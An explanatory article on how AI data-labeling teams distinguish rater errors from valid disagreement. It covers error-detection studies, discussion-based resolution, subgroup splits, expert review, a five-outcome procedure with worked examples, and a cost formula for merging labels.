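The definition of an error also makes popular labels less likely to count as errors, because a label counts as one only if every rater who gave it, whether one or all four, changes their mind. Raters withdrew 11% of their explanations overall. If they did so independently, a label with one explanation would be an error 11% of the time, and a label with two about 1% of the time.

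The two rounds took each of the four raters about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of their combined time per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether faster methods could find the withdrawn labels. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, out of 100, which is higher when real errors are nearer the top.

| Basis for the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
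|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 15 |
| How a small model learned each label (best version) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How many of the four raters chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| The other raters' judgments of the explanations | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4 found nearly as many errors in its top 100 as the other raters did. But of the 54 labels it wrongly suspected, at least 43 came from items with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would therefore have removed 46 errors and at least 43 valid labels from such items. The simple count among the four raters did well partly because, under the definition used, a label with several supporters is less likely to qualify as an error.

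The GPT-4 result is now old, and so are the models behind the later results at hand. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had four open models write explanations for the possible labels and then judge those explanations. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an average precision of 26.8. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because GPT-4 judged explanations written by people.

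Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the labels that remained and compared their predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers. Removing the labels that human raters had withdrawn slightly lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy. Removing the labels that the language models rejected raised the score in all 24 comparisons, but it made the predicted spread of votes match the crowd's less closely in 23 of them. The crowd's votes also contain mistakes, so a closer match would not prove that the remaining labels were more correct.

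### Which disagreements can discussion resolve?

Raters sometimes change a label only when someone shows them evidence they missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. In one, raters decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no formal definition of sarcasm. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

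The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter. Members discussed the item in writing over two rounds, then each privately chose a label or marked the item "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. After some people dropped out, the analysis covered 308 groups, about a third of which had only two active members.

Groups resolved sarcasm items, the supposedly subjective ones, slightly more readily, other things being equal, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reasons members gave for disagreeing were more informative than the type of task. If everyone in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of resolving the item were about nine times lower than if nobody did. The odds were about four times lower if everyone blamed an unclear definition, and similarly lower if everyone blamed contradictory evidence. A team that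 hears complaints about the definition should fix the definition instead of prolonging the discussion.

Agreement after a discussion can still be wrong. Schaekermann and colleagues had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about people and places. On these, discussion made individual labels more accurate, while reconsidering an item without discussion did not, even when raters could see how the others had voted. The two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. The scores also left out labels that raters had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some hard items. Groups that reached agreement were less likely to be right when more of their members thought the item needed an expert.

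Raters may also give in to pressure. In a study by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups that began split 2–1 ended up agreeing with the original majority about half the time. The researchers take this as evidence that their design discouraged conformity, but some dissenters may still have yielded, since the remaining groups include those that stayed divided as well as those the dissenter won over. The researchers had also promised a bonus when the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave members a reason to converge.

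To limit this pressure, a team can first show each rater the evidence and their own earlier reason, without the vote count, and record the answer privately. If a rater changes the label only after learning that others disagree, and can't point to anything new, the change doesn't prove the earlier label was wrong.

### Does the split follow groups of raters?

If most raters from one region or profession fall on the same side of a split, random clicks are unlikely to be the cause. Five labels on one item are too few to show this. If 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer response A, a team would need about 95 raters from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing many traits also produces false patterns. With ten unrelated traits and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

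*NUTMEG* (2025) combines evidence across items to deal with sparse labels. Its statistical model estimates how competent each rater is and looks for groups of raters whose labels consistently differ. In tests on artificial and real data, it discounted careless raters while inferring a separate answer for each group. The model can't show whether the groups differ in values or in knowledge.

Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members and academics labeled gang-related language differently. Suppose an academic reads a phrase as a threat, while people from the area know that it refers to a friend who died. The team can explain the phrase to both groups and collect new labels. If the groups now agree, they had differed in knowledge, and the team should use the informed label. If they still disagree, they may have different views of what counts as a threat.

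Dissent that doesn't follow a group pattern isn't necessarily noise. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much label variation may come from how individuals respond to particular items, and that raters' characteristics alone explain less. For example, two people of the same age and background can prefer different sympathy cards for good reasons.

### Do experts converge?

Expert review usually costs the most per item. If several specialists examine the evidence independently and reach the same answer, the question probably has a correct answer, and the team can use the specialists' answer instead of the vote.

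But experts can share a mistake. Before the 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers mainly to stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes many ulcers. A panel of leading specialists in 1975 would probably have agreed on the wrong explanation. If experts give their evidence as well as their answers, such mistakes are easier to correct later.

Experts can also agree on a matter of taste. Five newspaper editors may all prefer the shorter of two explanations because they trained in the same tradition, but readers who prefer the longer one aren't wrong. Experts also often disagree on subjective questions. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this disagreement as something to understand rather than just a problem with the data. A team should therefore ask experts who disagree whether they read the question differently, rely on different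 evidence or want different things from a response.

### A procedure with five outcomes

A team can't run every test on every item, but it can group similar items, test a sample of the disagreements in each group, and apply the result to the rest. Language models can help find difficult items for the sample. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labeled 825 utterances that experts had already labeled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. Models from different companies gave much more varied labels than models from the same company. The team should still sample items on which the models agree, because the models may all have made the same mistake.

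For each item or group of similar items, the team then takes the first outcome that fits:

1. Rewrite the question if careful readers understand it differently. Collect new labels and start again.
2. Keep the distribution if no evidence could settle the question. Set aside any labels that raters withdraw as mistakes, and keep the others as separate labels.
3. Adjudicate if a program can check the answer, if a rater cites specific evidence against the majority, or if a mistake could do serious harm. Also adjudicate if raters usually get similar items wrong.
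4. Weight the votes if items with known answers show that some raters are much more accurate than others.
5. Vote if raters have the evidence they need, are usually right, have similar skill and mostly make different mistakes.

If a rater labels the same response differently on a repeat test, the team needs to find out why before discarding the label. The rater may have changed their mind for a good reason, or may have seen the response beside different ones the second time.

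### Six items

Suppose a team applies the procedure to these six items, each with five raters.

| Item and question | Vote | What the team finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response says the Berlin Wall fell in 1991. Is the date right? | 4–1 for "no" | Raters had an encyclopedia entry beside the claim and are right on 92% of similar items. | Vote: the date is wrong |
| A function should identify leap years in today's calendar. It accepts every year divisible by 4. Is it correct? | 3–2 for "yes" | The function accepts 1900, which wasn't a leap year. | Adjudicate: the function is wrong |
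| A shop's chatbot promises that a parcel will arrive by Friday. The rule bans promised delivery dates and gives a similar example. Is this a breach? | 3–2 for "no" | On known items, the two raters who found a breach are right 95% of the time and the other three 60%. | Weight: the response breaks the rule |
| A birthday message jokes that the candles cost more than the cake. Is it appropriate? | 3–2 for "yes" | Some raters imagined a card from a friend and others a message from an employer. | Rewrite the question |
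| Two responses explain how to boil an egg, one in 40 words and one in 300. Which do you prefer? | 3–2 for the short one | All five make the same choice a month later and give a reason. | Keep the distribution |
| A response says women at average risk should start breast cancer screening at 40. Is this correct? | 4–1 for "yes" | Specialists cite guidelines that recommend different ages. | Adjudicate: the claim is disputed |

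A simple majority vote would have given the wrong answer for the function and the delivery promise. For the screening claim, the 4–1 majority would have hidden a dispute among specialists.

Raters need to answer two questions about the birthday joke. The team may be able to put "Does this break our rule against insulting people because of their age?" to a vote if the rule covers such jokes. "Would you send this to a friend?" is a matter of taste, so the team should keep each rater's label.

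Adjudicators may find that a claim depends on judgment and can't be marked true or false. For example, screening from age 40 finds some cancers earlier but also leads to more false alarms, and specialists can disagree about whether the benefit is worth it. If the response instead said that a specific organization recommends starting at 40, the team could check that organization's current guideline.

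A small change to the prompt can also change the outcome. If the user had asked for egg instructions in under 50 words, the 300-word response would exceed a limit that anyone can check. Raters could still prefer it, but they couldn't correctly say that it followed the instruction.

### The cost of choosing wrongly

If a team treats an error as a valid difference, it may teach a model to repeat the error. If it treats a valid difference as an error, it may teach the model to serve only the people who won the vote. Suppose v is the probability that a dissenting label is valid, M is the cost of merging a valid label away, and E is the cost of keeping an error. Merging has the lower expected cost when

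v × M < (1 − v) × E, or equivalently v < E / (E + M)

For the egg instructions, keeping one careless click may do little harm. If merging a real preference does twice as much harm, the team should keep the dissenting label unless the chance that it is valid is below one third. For a claim about a drug dose, the team should adjudicate. Keeping an error there might do 50 times as much harm as losing a valid label, so the formula favors merging unless the dissent is at least 98% likely to be valid. But the formula assumes that the majority is right whenever the dissenter is wrong, which is too risky an assumption here.

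The size of an error matters too. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that choosing a neighboring category usually does less harm than a larger mistake. For example, recording "slightly better" as "much better" exaggerates a preference, while choosing the wrong response reverses it.

How much merging harms users also depends on whether the same users keep losing. Suppose 100 items each split users 60–40. If the splits are unrelated, each user is on the losing side about 40 times. If the same 40% of users lose every time, they get the response they like less on all 100 items. Users lose an average of 40 times in both cases, but in the second case all the losses fall on one group.

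*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) emphasizes this kind of loss. It argues that better training and instructions can often reduce errors, but that developers can't and shouldn't eliminate valid differences. It also cites Zhang and colleagues' figures as evidence that errors explain fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets, although those figures count faults in the responses, not mistakes by raters.

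The two mistakes also differ in how easily a team can discover them. Someone who knows the history can spot a wrong date in a finished system's answer. A system that always gives short instructions makes no factual mistake, and it will score well on a test set whose labels also record only the majority's preference. To find this problem, the team has to ask the users who wanted more detail.
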